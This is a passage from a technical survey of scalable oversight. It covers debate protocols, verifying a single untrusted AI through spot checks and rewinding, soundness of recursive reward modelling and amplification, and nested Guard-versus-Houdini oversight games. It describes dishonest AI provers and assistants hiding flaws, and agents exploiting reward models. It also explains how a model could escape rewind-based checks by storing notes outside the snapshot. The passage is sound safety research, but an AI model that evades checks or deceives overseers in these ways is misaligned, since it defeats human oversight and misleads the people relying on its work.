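Alice's answer at the start of the next round is also false with at least this probability. This continues through all d rounds with probability at least ρ^−d, and then the judge contradicts her. Alice also loses if she fails a check earlier, which only increases Bob's chance of winning.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. If the parties repeat the debate and a single loss counts against Alice, the chance of catching her in k runs is at least 1 − (63/64)^k, which reaches 99% at k = 293. The judge answers one question per run, so she needs at most 293 judgements, while the full tree with 99 subclaims per split has 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

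The savings depend heavily on the size of the majority. In each row below, Alice reports the same number of true subclaims at every split.

| Subclaims reported true, out of 99 | Lies needed if the conclusion is false | ρ | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a lie at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | about 3,500 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

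A liar wants to report the narrowest possible majority, so the protocol needs a limit on ρ. If the limit is 4, Alice must report at least 66 true subclaims, because 65 would give ρ = 65/16, which is slightly more than 4.

Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. The weights are obvious for a majority vote, but they may be hard to compute for an irregular rule with many inputs, since q subclaims can have up to 2^q sensitive blocks. An honest Alice needs to know more than Bob because she has to answer every subclaim he might pick, which means 297 answers per run in the example.

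An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so repetition doesn't hurt her as long as the judge is never wrong. If the judge made independent mistakes on 1% of questions, Alice would lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. The parties would then need a rule under which a single loss doesn't decide the outcome. With a perfect judge, the guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, because it covers each question separately and Bob's honest strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

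### Why more clever questioning doesn't help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about the judge's opinions only by asking her. Consider a tree of claims where each split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. They let an honest Bob and the judge work together as one checker, show the checker the whole tree in advance, and let it choose each question in light of earlier answers. If it reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the judge's opinions turn out to be, the number m of questions it asks her must satisfy

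m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error, the checker needs at least 63 answers. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times as many.

The proof uses the hide-and-seek game again, this time on the leaves. When the claim is true, the checker's probabilities of asking about each leaf add up to at most m. The sensitivities of the separate splits multiply, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. There is therefore a set of leaves where reversing the judge's answers would overturn the conclusion, but the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If a second judge disagrees with the first on exactly those leaves, the claim is false by her standards, but the checker will usually see the same answers and reach the same verdict.

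The argument assumes that every leaf asks a different question. If all the leaves asked the same one, a single answer would settle everything.

It also treats the judge as a black box, so her answer to one question gives no information about her answer to another. Bob and the judge share the budget of m questions, because Bob too can learn her opinions only by asking. This is why the bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge answers at most one question. As Li and colleagues point out, that protocol would still take time proportional to the number of leaves here, since Bob would have to work through the entire tree.

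A real Bob would know a good deal about human judgement before the debate began. A language model that has read thousands of social science papers may recognise a bad paper immediately, and if it can identify Alice's lie directly, it needs to ask the judge only one question. The lower bound does not apply to such a Bob. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which resembles the second possibility Barnes described. They consider it implausible that anyone could open the black box completely, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, because that would require reading the code of human judgement.

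### True arguments that remain out of reach

Many ordinary arguments fail if any one step is wrong. If each claim depends on 99 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 99, and over three levels ρ^d is 970,299, the number of leaves in the tree. Random sampling then takes more judgements than reading every leaf. Repeatedly halving a long computation has the same problem. Both halves must be right, so ρ is only 2 at each split, but over many halvings Bob does no better than an opponent who guesses blindly.

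The 200-page contract is another case. If Alice says that every page is good, ρ is 200. Showing that a contract is bad is much easier, because the conclusion depends only on the one bad page she names, so ρ is 1.

Alice can also lose when her conclusion is true, if the majority is narrow. If 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption, honest answers give ρ = 60/11, or about 5.5, which exceeds a limit of 4. Reporting 66 instead would take at least six lies, which repeated runs would probably expose. She can still win if she finds a different, stable argument for the same conclusion, since the protocol requires only one.

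Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about meta-analyses, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the result changes. This reasoning is persuasive where evidence accumulates, as in much of social science, but less so for software security, where one faulty line can make an entire program unsafe. The claim that a program has no such line is sensitive because of its content, and choosing better evidence may not change that.

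Redundancy also doesn't help if Alice can't answer the extra questions. Irving notes that one could rewrite almost any problem using polynomials over a finite field, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, to get many mutually supporting subclaims. But Alice would generally have no feasible way to compute the polynomials' values, so she could not defend the subclaims.

Short arguments are safe even when every step matters. A proof with two lemmas that the judge can check directly has ρ = 2 and one level, so seven runs catch a false lemma with a probability above 99%, and the judge could also just check both lemmas. Barnes describes the general requirement as a trade-off between stability and compactness, where what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is lying. In the October 2026 protocol that rate is at least ρ^−d per run, so an overseer who can make 10,000 judgements and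 wants to catch a lie with 99% probability can handle arguments with ρ^d up to about 2,170. That limit allows five levels at ρ = 4, but only one level of 99 steps that must all be right.

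## Can a single untrusted AI be checked without an honest opponent?

In a debate, the opponent tells the judge where to look for errors. Without an opponent, the verifier has to find them itself, and for some tasks it cannot do so without repeating most of the work. Two groups of researchers showed in 2026 that a verifier can still check a single AI system with little work if a few wrong answers could not change the result.

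### Why no protocol covers every task

Suppose an AI system claims that all 200 pages of a contract are harmless, and only a lawyer's opinion can settle whether a page is. The claim is true by the standards of a lawyer who would approve every page, but false by those of a second lawyer who would reject only one page. A dishonest system facing the second lawyer can send exactly the messages an honest system would send if it faced the first, so the verifier can't detect the false claim unless it asks the second lawyer about the page he rejects.

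If the verifier asks about q pages, and the rejected page is equally likely to be any of the 200, then

Pr[the verifier asks about the rejected page] = q/200

A verifier that always accepts the true claim therefore accepts the false one with probability at least 1 − q/200. To bring the soundness error down to 1/3, it has to ask about at least 134 pages. Asking the AI system cleverer questions doesn't help, because its replies are the same whether the claim is true or false. Limiting the system's computing power doesn't help either, because it can cheat by running the honest program with one opinion changed.

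Guan and colleagues cite impossibility results of this kind going back to a 1988 paper by Fortnow and Sipser. Chiesa and Liu proved in 2020 that some computations with an oracle have no written proof that a verifier can check with far fewer queries than the computation makes. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) extended this to succinct arguments, which are short proofs that a verifier can check much faster than it could redo the computation. The theorem concerns a random oracle, whose answers to different questions are unrelated. It holds even if the prover and verifier exchange messages, and even if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. Barbara and colleagues note that researchers have built succinct arguments for other kinds of oracle.

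### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the task. Let C be a procedure that asks ℓ questions of an oracle O. They call C ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when at most εℓ of the answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change which questions C asks later, but correct answers to those new questions do not count as wrong.

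Take a procedure that collects 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and outputs "yes" if more than half of them are "yes". Suppose the true number is 340. Up to 160 wrong answers would leave the output at "no", so on this input the procedure tolerates an error rate of ε = 0.16. An AI system that wants the verifier to accept "yes" has to lie about at least 161 answers. If the verifier checks t of the system's answers at random, allowing repeats, the chance that it misses every lie is at most

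(1 − 0.161)^t

With 27 checks this is below 1%. The same 27 checks would do for a million judgements in the same proportions, because only the share of lies matters. In general, t checks miss every lie with probability at most (1 − ε)^t ≤ e^(−εt). The number of checks therefore has to be a small multiple of 1/ε, and 2/ε checks already bring the chance down to about 14%. (In the terms that Li and colleagues use for debate, an ε-robust procedure with a fixed list of questions has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/ε.)

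Like the debate researchers, Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the answers come from error-prone people. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works less well for their opening example, the contract that is good only if every passage is right. With one judgement on each of 200 pages, one lie can hide a bad page. If the verifier's procedure instead takes a majority of k judgements per page, a liar has to falsify about k/2 of the 200k answers, which is one in 400 whatever k is. At 2/ε checks, the verifier would need about 800 judgements, while a lawyer could read every page once with 200. Asking several people protects against their independent mistakes, but it doesn't make a lie easier to find. Chen and colleagues list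 turning redundancy into a general theory of robust tasks as an open problem.

### Why the prover has to commit first

Spot checks catch lies only if the AI system has fixed its answers before the verifier chooses which to check. Otherwise the system can wait to hear which 27 answers the verifier wants, give those truthfully, and claim that the missing "yes" answers are among the ones the verifier didn't check. A verifier could prevent this by reading the whole list first, but for a long computation that would take too much time.

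When the input alone determines all the questions, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs no commitment. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would support the claim.

1. The prover and verifier run the proof of proximity on the list of questions and answers. At the end, the verifier names the few entries it wants to read.
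2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle to check the answers.
3. The prover shows, with an ordinary interactive proof, that C really asks those questions at those places. This part involves no human judgement, so the methods behind IP = PSPACE work.

Steps 2 and 3 leave the prover almost no chance to lie about an entry that the verifier reads, so the verifier is in effect reading the true list. If the claim is false, more than an ε fraction of that list would have to change for C to accept, so the proof of proximity fails with high probability.

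Step 3 fails when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a lawyer's first 500 answers decide which clauses the next 500 questions are about. To check that a later question is the right one, the verifier needs a second proof of proximity, about the first 500 answers. But this proof shows only that some list close to the true one leads to that question. Many lists are that close, and the prover could pick a convenient one after hearing which later questions the verifier wants to check.

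Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover send a checksum, a short summary, of each group of answers at the start. If two different lists are both close to the same third list, their checksums differ. So at most one nearby list matches the checksum, and the prover can no longer switch between nearby lists.

Two sums are enough to tell apart all lists that differ from a given list in at most one place. For the five answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the plain sum is 3. Multiplying each answer by its position before adding gives 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Reversing the answer in position i changes the first sum by 1 and the second by i, so each possible change gives a different pair of sums. Allowing for k changes takes 2k numbers, which the prover computes in a similar way.

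Lists that are far apart can have the same checksum, but the proof of proximity already excludes distant lists. The method therefore needs no unproven conjecture and works against provers with unlimited computing power. Its drawback is a long checksum. If up to 1% of a million answers may be wrong, the checksum has to allow for 10,000 changes, which takes about 20,000 numbers.

### What the four protocols cost

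Chen and colleagues prove four theorems. In the table below, n is the length of the input, D is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the previous one, and d is the number of groups of questions when each group depends on the answers to earlier ones. The soundness error is 2^−σ in the first two rows. The resource bounds omit logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the cryptographic security parameter.

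| Task | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | Any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with a hash function | Provers with feasible computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle, not necessarily robust | Provers with feasible computing power | 1 | n | log n |

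In the first two protocols, the verifier asks few questions but can still need a lot of machine time because of the term εℓD. A designer can reduce that term by choosing a smaller ε, since a procedure that tolerates errors in 10% of answers also tolerates them in 0.1%. With a million questions and D = 100, lowering ε from 10% to 0.1% reduces εℓD from 10 million to 100,000, but it raises 1/ε from 10 to 1,000, and a person may have to answer the extra questions.

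If a hash fingerprint replaces the checksums, the verifier needs few rounds and little time. It checks 2/ε random entries, and the prover also proves that the list behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed result. One run has a soundness error of 1/2 according to the theorem, so reducing the error to one in a million takes 20 runs.

The protocol for low-degree oracles needs only one question because a polynomial spreads any lie across the whole field. The prover encodes its questions in a polynomial G and the answers in a polynomial F, so that honest answers satisfy

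F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z in the field

The prover commits to F and G and proves that C accepts with those questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, obtains F(u) and G(u), and uses the oracle to check that they match. If even one answer is false, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, so they can agree at only a limited number of points. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 10, that number is at most 10 million. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a random point hits one of them with a probability of at most about 3 in 10³².

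The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because no one can change just one of such an oracle's answers: changing one value of a low-degree polynomial changes nearly all the others. If the polynomial encodes a database, its value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to compute it from the entire database.

### What reliance on cryptography costs

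The hash protocol depends on the conjecture about fingerprints, and the low-degree protocol depends on the difficulty of SIS, the lattice problem of finding a small combination of given vectors that adds up to zero. Nobody has proved either assumption.

Guan and colleagues are wary of such assumptions because of three preprints from October 2026. OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which is credited to Anthropic's model Claude, both claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis. The third, by Akshima, Bacho and colleagues, presents an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. All three are still under review, and their claims are not established theorems.

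Even if correct, they would not directly break the two protocols, because neither protocol uses elliptic curves and both theorems assume only that no polynomial-time program can solve the underlying problem. An algorithm can be much faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. A designer might still have to use longer fingerprints, and would have less reason to trust the remaining conjectures.

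Cryptography also adds work. Deployed proof systems usually generate the verifier's random challenges with a hash function, so the prover and verifier don't need to interact. A dishonest prover can then retry in private until it gets challenges it can pass, so the designer has to set the security level high enough that retrying is very unlikely to work. The prover must also compute all of a long proof in order to hash it, including parts the verifier will never read.

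### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that controls the machine running an AI system can prevent the system from adapting its answers to earlier questions, without using cryptography. Guan and colleagues define a rewindable interactive proof, in which the verifier may save the system's state at any point and later resume from it. Suppose the system has prepared 1,000 answers. The verifier saves the state, asks for answer 17, restores the state and asks for answer 402. The system then has no memory of being asked for answer 17. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, as if the system had written out the full list beforehand.

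The saved state has to include the system's source of random numbers. With that condition, one run goes like this:

1. The prover carries out the computation and keeps an encoded record of every step, including a claimed answer to each oracle question. It uses an error-correcting code, so any two valid records differ in many places.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the record, restoring the prover's state before each one, and checks that the record is close to a valid computation with the claimed result.
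3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε oracle questions at random and recovers each question and its claimed answer from the record, with the prover's help.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

If the claim is false, the verifier can go wrong in three ways. It may accept a record that is not close to a valid one (probability at most 1/12), recover a wrong entry (at most 1/12), or pick only questions that the prover answered truthfully (at most 1/6). The total probability of error is therefore at most 1/3. Thirteen runs bring the error below one in a million.

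For a procedure of S steps with an input of length n and an output of length m, the theorem gives the following costs, again without logarithmic factors:

questions to the oracle: 1/ε

verifier's time: n + m + 1/ε

honest prover's time: n + m + S + 1/ε

Before the first run, the verifier must also read the procedure's description, which takes time proportional to n + m + S. It can reuse the result for every later input. After that, its time does not depend on the number of steps, which is a large improvement on the checksum protocols. The soundness bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

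Two AI systems that cannot communicate could replace the rewinding, since the verifier can ask one of them a question and compare the other's answer. That is much less efficient. If the verifier needs 100 replies, a soundness error of 1/3 with rewinding becomes

1 − (1 − 1/3)/100 ≈ 0.993

with two separate systems. Bringing this below 1% would take about 690 runs, compared with five runs with rewinding.

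### Storage that the verifier does not rewind

The guarantee fails if a dishonest prover can store information somewhere the verifier does not restore. An AI system with access to a file outside the snapshot could note each question there and read the notes after every rewind. It would then know which entries the verifier had already read and could fit its next answer to them. Leaving a message on a website or with another copy of itself would have the same effect.

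Guan and colleagues' protocol lets the prover consult an oracle, which the prover could also use to store information if the oracle's answers depended on earlier questions. They exclude this by defining an oracle as a fixed function. But a person who remembers what the system asked last time does not fit this definition, and neither does a search engine that adapts to its users.

An overseer can meet the condition by cutting off outside connections during the check and running the model on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine whose entire state the overseer can save. A customer who can only reach the model over the internet cannot do this and would have to trust the company that runs it. Rewinding replaces an assumption about mathematics with one about the overseer's own computers, which has the advantage that the overseer can inspect them. But a more capable model may be better at hiding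 information where it survives the rewind, so this ability matters as well as computing power.

### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits, in a variation on the debate experiment by Irving and colleagues. They trained a classifier of the same design as the original judge and used it as the oracle. The procedure ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether it detected a given digit in a majority of them.

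The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million. At each size, the researchers ran the protocol once on each of up to 50 images, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰).

| Views of the image | Oracle questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct computation | Prover's time, as a multiple of direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
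| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

All figures are medians. The verifier asked about 76 questions at every size because the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. This fits the formula for random checks, which gives 77 checks at ε = 0.31 to push (1 − ε)^t below 2⁻⁴¹, the share of the error that the researchers assigned to this step. In computing time, the verifier broke even with direct computation at about seven million views. The experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table at 0.23 billionths of a second per view, so a slower oracle would make the break-even point much lower. When a person needs several minutes for each answer, the number of questions matters more than the computing time.

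The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how much work it takes, but it tests a favourable case. The researchers chose the first 50 images for which the procedure, using 256 views, gave the right digit and tolerated at least one wrong answer in eight. They also calculated ε by counting how many of the classifier's answers would have to change to alter the result, which requires knowing all the answers. An overseer who does not want to ask every question needs another reason to believe ε is large enough. If the true value is smaller than assumed, the random checks may miss the lies.

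As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a majority vote doesn't need a prover. The verifier could estimate the vote by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The protocol is useful for procedures that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment included neither. The experiment also ignored the resources needed to save and restore the prover, although restoring a real AI model requires copying its state each time.

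Their second experiment used no oracle. Flock is an advanced proof system for ordinary computations, such as large batches of the BLAKE3 hash function. The researchers replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock's interactive protocol with rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's, and on the largest batch it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

Part of this gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock is designed so that each private attempt to cheat succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸, while the rewinding version allows an error of about 2⁻⁴². Guan and colleagues consider this sufficient because a dishonest prover gets one attempt per run and the verifier sees if it fails. That seems reasonable as long as someone responds to a failed attempt instead of just starting the next run.

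### Models that learn to prove their answers

The provers in these experiments were ordinary programs that followed the protocol. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum instead train the AI model itself to be the prover. They proposed these "self-proving models" in 2024.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example of an answer that a model could prove. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof consists of two whole numbers, −1 and 3:

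(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer fails one of the checks, however the model arrived at it. If the model finds the right answer but gets the two numbers in the proof wrong, the verifier still rejects it, and more training may fix that.

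Training a model to satisfy a verifier does not make the verifier sound. That requires an existing proof system for the computation, with a theorem that no false answer passes. Chen and colleagues extend such proof systems to computations that consult an oracle, and therefore see their work as complementary. A developer could in principle train a model to act as the prover in one of the protocols for robust procedures, but nobody has reported doing so.

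All of these methods also require the verifier to have the procedure C, even if the verifier is too weak to carry it out. A law firm, for example, might be able to write down how it would review a contract with unlimited time. For many tasks people want to give advanced AI systems, nobody can write such a procedure, and Chen and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

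## Is there a soundness proof for recursive reward modelling or amplification?

Nobody has proved either method sound. In recursive reward modelling people judge finished work, and in amplification they break up questions as they go, so neither method needs a complete written procedure. But the arguments for both assume that the AI assistants are honest or that training reaches a perfect result, and a soundness proof must hold without either assumption. No such proof appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

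### Training each evaluator with the last one

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe recursive reward modelling as a series of stages. At stage k, people train an agent Aₖ with the help of an earlier agent, Aₖ₋₁:

1. Aₖ attempts the task, and people judge the results with help from Aₖ₋₁. At the first stage they judge without help.
2. A reward model learns to predict these assisted judgements.
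3. Reinforcement learning adjusts Aₖ toward results that the reward model scores highly. This happens while people are still giving feedback, so they can correct the reward model if Aₖ exploits its mistakes.
4. Aₖ helps people judge the work of the next agent.

To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, people would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow each character's development. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel.

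The argument for the method resembles a proof by induction. People can judge A₁ unaided, so A₁ learns to do what they want. If Aₖ₋₁ does what they want, it helps them judge Aₖ accurately, and Aₖ learns to do what they want too. The argument has two main premises. The first is that evaluating work is easier than producing it, since otherwise people could not train a suitable assistant before they had the agent itself. The second is that assisted judgements stay accurate from one stage to the next. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume the first and leave the second as an open question.

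We can write the open question as a formula. Let εₖ be the share of wrong judgements at stage k. Suppose each stage multiplies the errors it inherits by c and adds new errors of δ:

εₖ = c·εₖ₋₁ + δ

With δ = 1% and c = 2, the error rate rises over five stages from 1% to 3%, 7%, 15% and 31%. With c = 1/2, it never exceeds 2%. Leike and colleagues suggest reducing errors by using several assistants, or by training assistants to look for mistakes, but nobody has proved that c would then stay below 1.

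### Amplification and its ideal form

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, train a question-answering system X with four processes that run at the same time:

1. A person H answers a question by asking X a fixed number of subquestions and combining the replies.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies.
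3. H′ and X answer many more questions in the same way, which saves the person's time.
4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only easy questions. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. The method works as long as H with several copies of X does at least slightly better than one copy alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H". With five subquestions per question and ten levels of splitting, the bottom level of that team would have almost ten million members. Researchers call the idealised team HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

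Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five puzzles with known answers. In one, X received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to output an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. A simple program took the place of H and split each question in half. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, it queried X for the position after ten, then for the position ten shuffles after that. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a system trained on the right answers. But its accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a right answer depends on several right subanswers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems.

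In theory, amplification can reach PSPACE, as debate can. Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE can be defined equivalently by adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives a proof in which H receives the contents of a computer's memory, carries out one step, and asks X for the final result from there. At the last step H can see the result directly, and the right answer passes back one step at a time to the start. The post also covers recursive reward modelling. A July 2020 follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends both results to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

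These theorems apply only to a model that has reached the exact optimum of its training objective. Suppose a computation passes through 1,000 memory states and ends in "yes", but X answers "no" for every state. For each of the first 999 states, H asks X about the next state, gets "no" and answers "no". X matches its training target on 999 of 1,000 questions, although all its answers are wrong. Training can correct this only if the last state comes up often enough for X to learn the right answer there, and the correction must then spread backward through the other 999 states.

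One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that if PSPACE problems have no fast algorithms, nobody can build a machine that reaches such an optimum. The theorems would then not establish the safety of any real system. Another replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum. Both points seem right. The theorems show which questions the methods could answer in principle, which is closer to completeness than to soundness.

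### Where a soundness proof would break down

A soundness theorem for recursive reward modelling would have to hold for every bad piece of work and every strategy of the agent and its assistant. For a contract with one ruinous clause, it would have to show that the lawyer reviewing it rejects it whatever her assistant does, that the reward model gives it a low score, and that both results still hold after many stages.

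An assistant that summarises the contract can leave out the clause. The lawyer then sees the same summary as she would for a harmless contract, so she can't tell the two contracts apart unless she reads the page with the clause herself. Leike and colleagues allow the agent and the assistant to be copies of the same model, in which case a dishonest agent may well have a dishonest assistant. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of X are easier to coordinate than people, because training gives them no conflicting interests. Training may turn out that way, but a soundness proof also has to cover the case where it doesn't.

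Even honest assistants may check the wrong things. If people forget to evaluate some aspect of the work, the evaluation doesn't constrain what the agent does there. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another criticise the list for omissions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an extra safeguard for amplification, in which a person inspects the current model during training with that model's help. The person and model together are more capable than the model alone, so they may notice deception that an unaided person would miss. But because the person relies on the model being inspected, the safeguard is weakest when that model is already dishonest.

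Errors also add up when everyone is honest. If an answer depends on 100 independent judgements and each is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To get all 100 judgements right with 99% probability, the error rate per judgement would have to be about 0.01%. Taking the majority of three assistants for each judgement would cut the error rate to 0.03% and raise the chance of getting all 100 right from 37% to 97%, but only if the assistants make mistakes independently, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. One wrong judgement can spoil the conclusion if the argument is not stable, and neither recursive reward modelling nor amplification requires stability.

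The nearest recent theorem, in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), gives a guarantee for a different method, in which language models improve by repeatedly scoring their own answers. The proof covers a simplified linear model, and the paper describes extending it to modern neural networks as a major open problem. The method also has no human judge for a dishonest system to mislead.

### Reward models under adversarial optimisation

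A reward model can be accurate on typical work and still be unsafe to train against, because training pushes the agent toward work that the model overrates. Suppose one piece of work in 10,000 is bad but gets the top score. A randomly chosen piece will almost never be one of these, but an agent that tries 50,000 pieces and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

Leike and colleagues describe an example from Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Continued human feedback can correct such mistakes, but people have to notice them first.

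In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly. The language model reliably found such answers even for Nemotron 340B, one of the leading reward models at the time. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made it more robust and made later training against it more stable. Training on the mistakes that the search finds is a useful defence, but it doesn't bound the mistakes that remain.

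*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested how learned verifiers hold up as the search gets harder. A system wrote many candidate programs, a learned verifier chose the one it rated highest, and an exact check showed whether that program worked. As the search got harder, the learned verifiers' relative soundness, the paper's measure of how well they hold up, fell from 0.94 to 0.32. With a sound verifier, more candidates only improved the results. Checking the system's current outputs and adding the results to the verifier's training data took about a tenth as many labels as checking random programs, which supports Leike and colleagues' advice to keep collecting feedback during training. However, the paper is presented as a proof of concept, and its remedy needs an exact check, which the lawyer lacks.

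### Why an assistant might not object

In debate, the opponent earns reward by exposing errors, whereas in recursive reward modelling the assistant earns reward when people think it has helped them. People who don't know about an error can't penalise the assistant for not mentioning it.

Leike and colleagues compare two stages of their method to a formula with two quantifiers:

∃x ∀y: φ(x, y)

In recursive reward modelling, the agent proposes x, the assistant responds with y, and a person judges whether φ(x, y) is true. In debate, y comes from an opponent who wins if φ(x, y) is false. For example, if x is a contract and y is the page the person will inspect, an opponent would choose the page with a ruinous clause, but an assistant may choose a harmless one.

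Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification instead depends on lying being harder than asking questions that expose the lie, and that a person has to think of those questions. This is difficult when many are possible. If a traveller can compare any two places, a debate about the best holiday needs only two moves, in which one debater names a place and the other names a better one. Amplification would have to compare places in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes 20 rounds for a million places.

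Amplification could overcome this disadvantage by rewarding the model that asks the questions when it exposes inconsistencies in the answers. It would then be much like debate and share its problem with obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that amplification and recursive reward modelling have much in common with debate.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

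Jan Leike defended the first premise of recursive reward modelling in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare phones they could never build. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, a paper that took over 1,000 hours to write gets about 12 hours of review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Leike also reports that AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. He doesn't expect recursive reward modelling to scale indefinitely, but he thinks it only has to work until AI systems can do much of the alignment research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

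The conference figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the usual acceptance rate, would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw.

Leike mentions some exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He also says that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. If nobody dares to run a program because it might contain a trap, writing a new one could be easier than finding the trap. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises a similar concern, that people may be better at judging proposals from other people trying to solve a problem than proposals from a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest score.

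Leike also argues from P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and which would mean that many problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check. This would help the lawyer if she had to confirm that a contract contains a ruinous clause, because someone could point to it. But before she approves the contract, she has to check that it contains no such clause.

Leike and colleagues noted that evaluation may be no easier than generation when the answer is just yes or no, and suggested asking for an explanation as well. But rewarding right answers doesn't ensure valid explanations, as *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) found with logic problems. A model earned a reward of 1 for a right answer in the required format and 0.1 for a wrong one. Its answers became much more accurate, but its score for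 valid reasoning, as graded by a GPT model, rose only from 9% to 22%. The reward would also have to depend on the explanation, which someone would have to check.

Leike's claim is plausible for most useful work by people or systems that are not trying to deceive anyone. It offers much less support for soundness, which must hold even when a dishonest system designs its work to pass the evaluation.

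### How often would nested oversight succeed?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a chain of overseers fails. In such a chain, which they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They studied single links as games between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight.

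The researchers had language models play each game in both roles and calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, from the results. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

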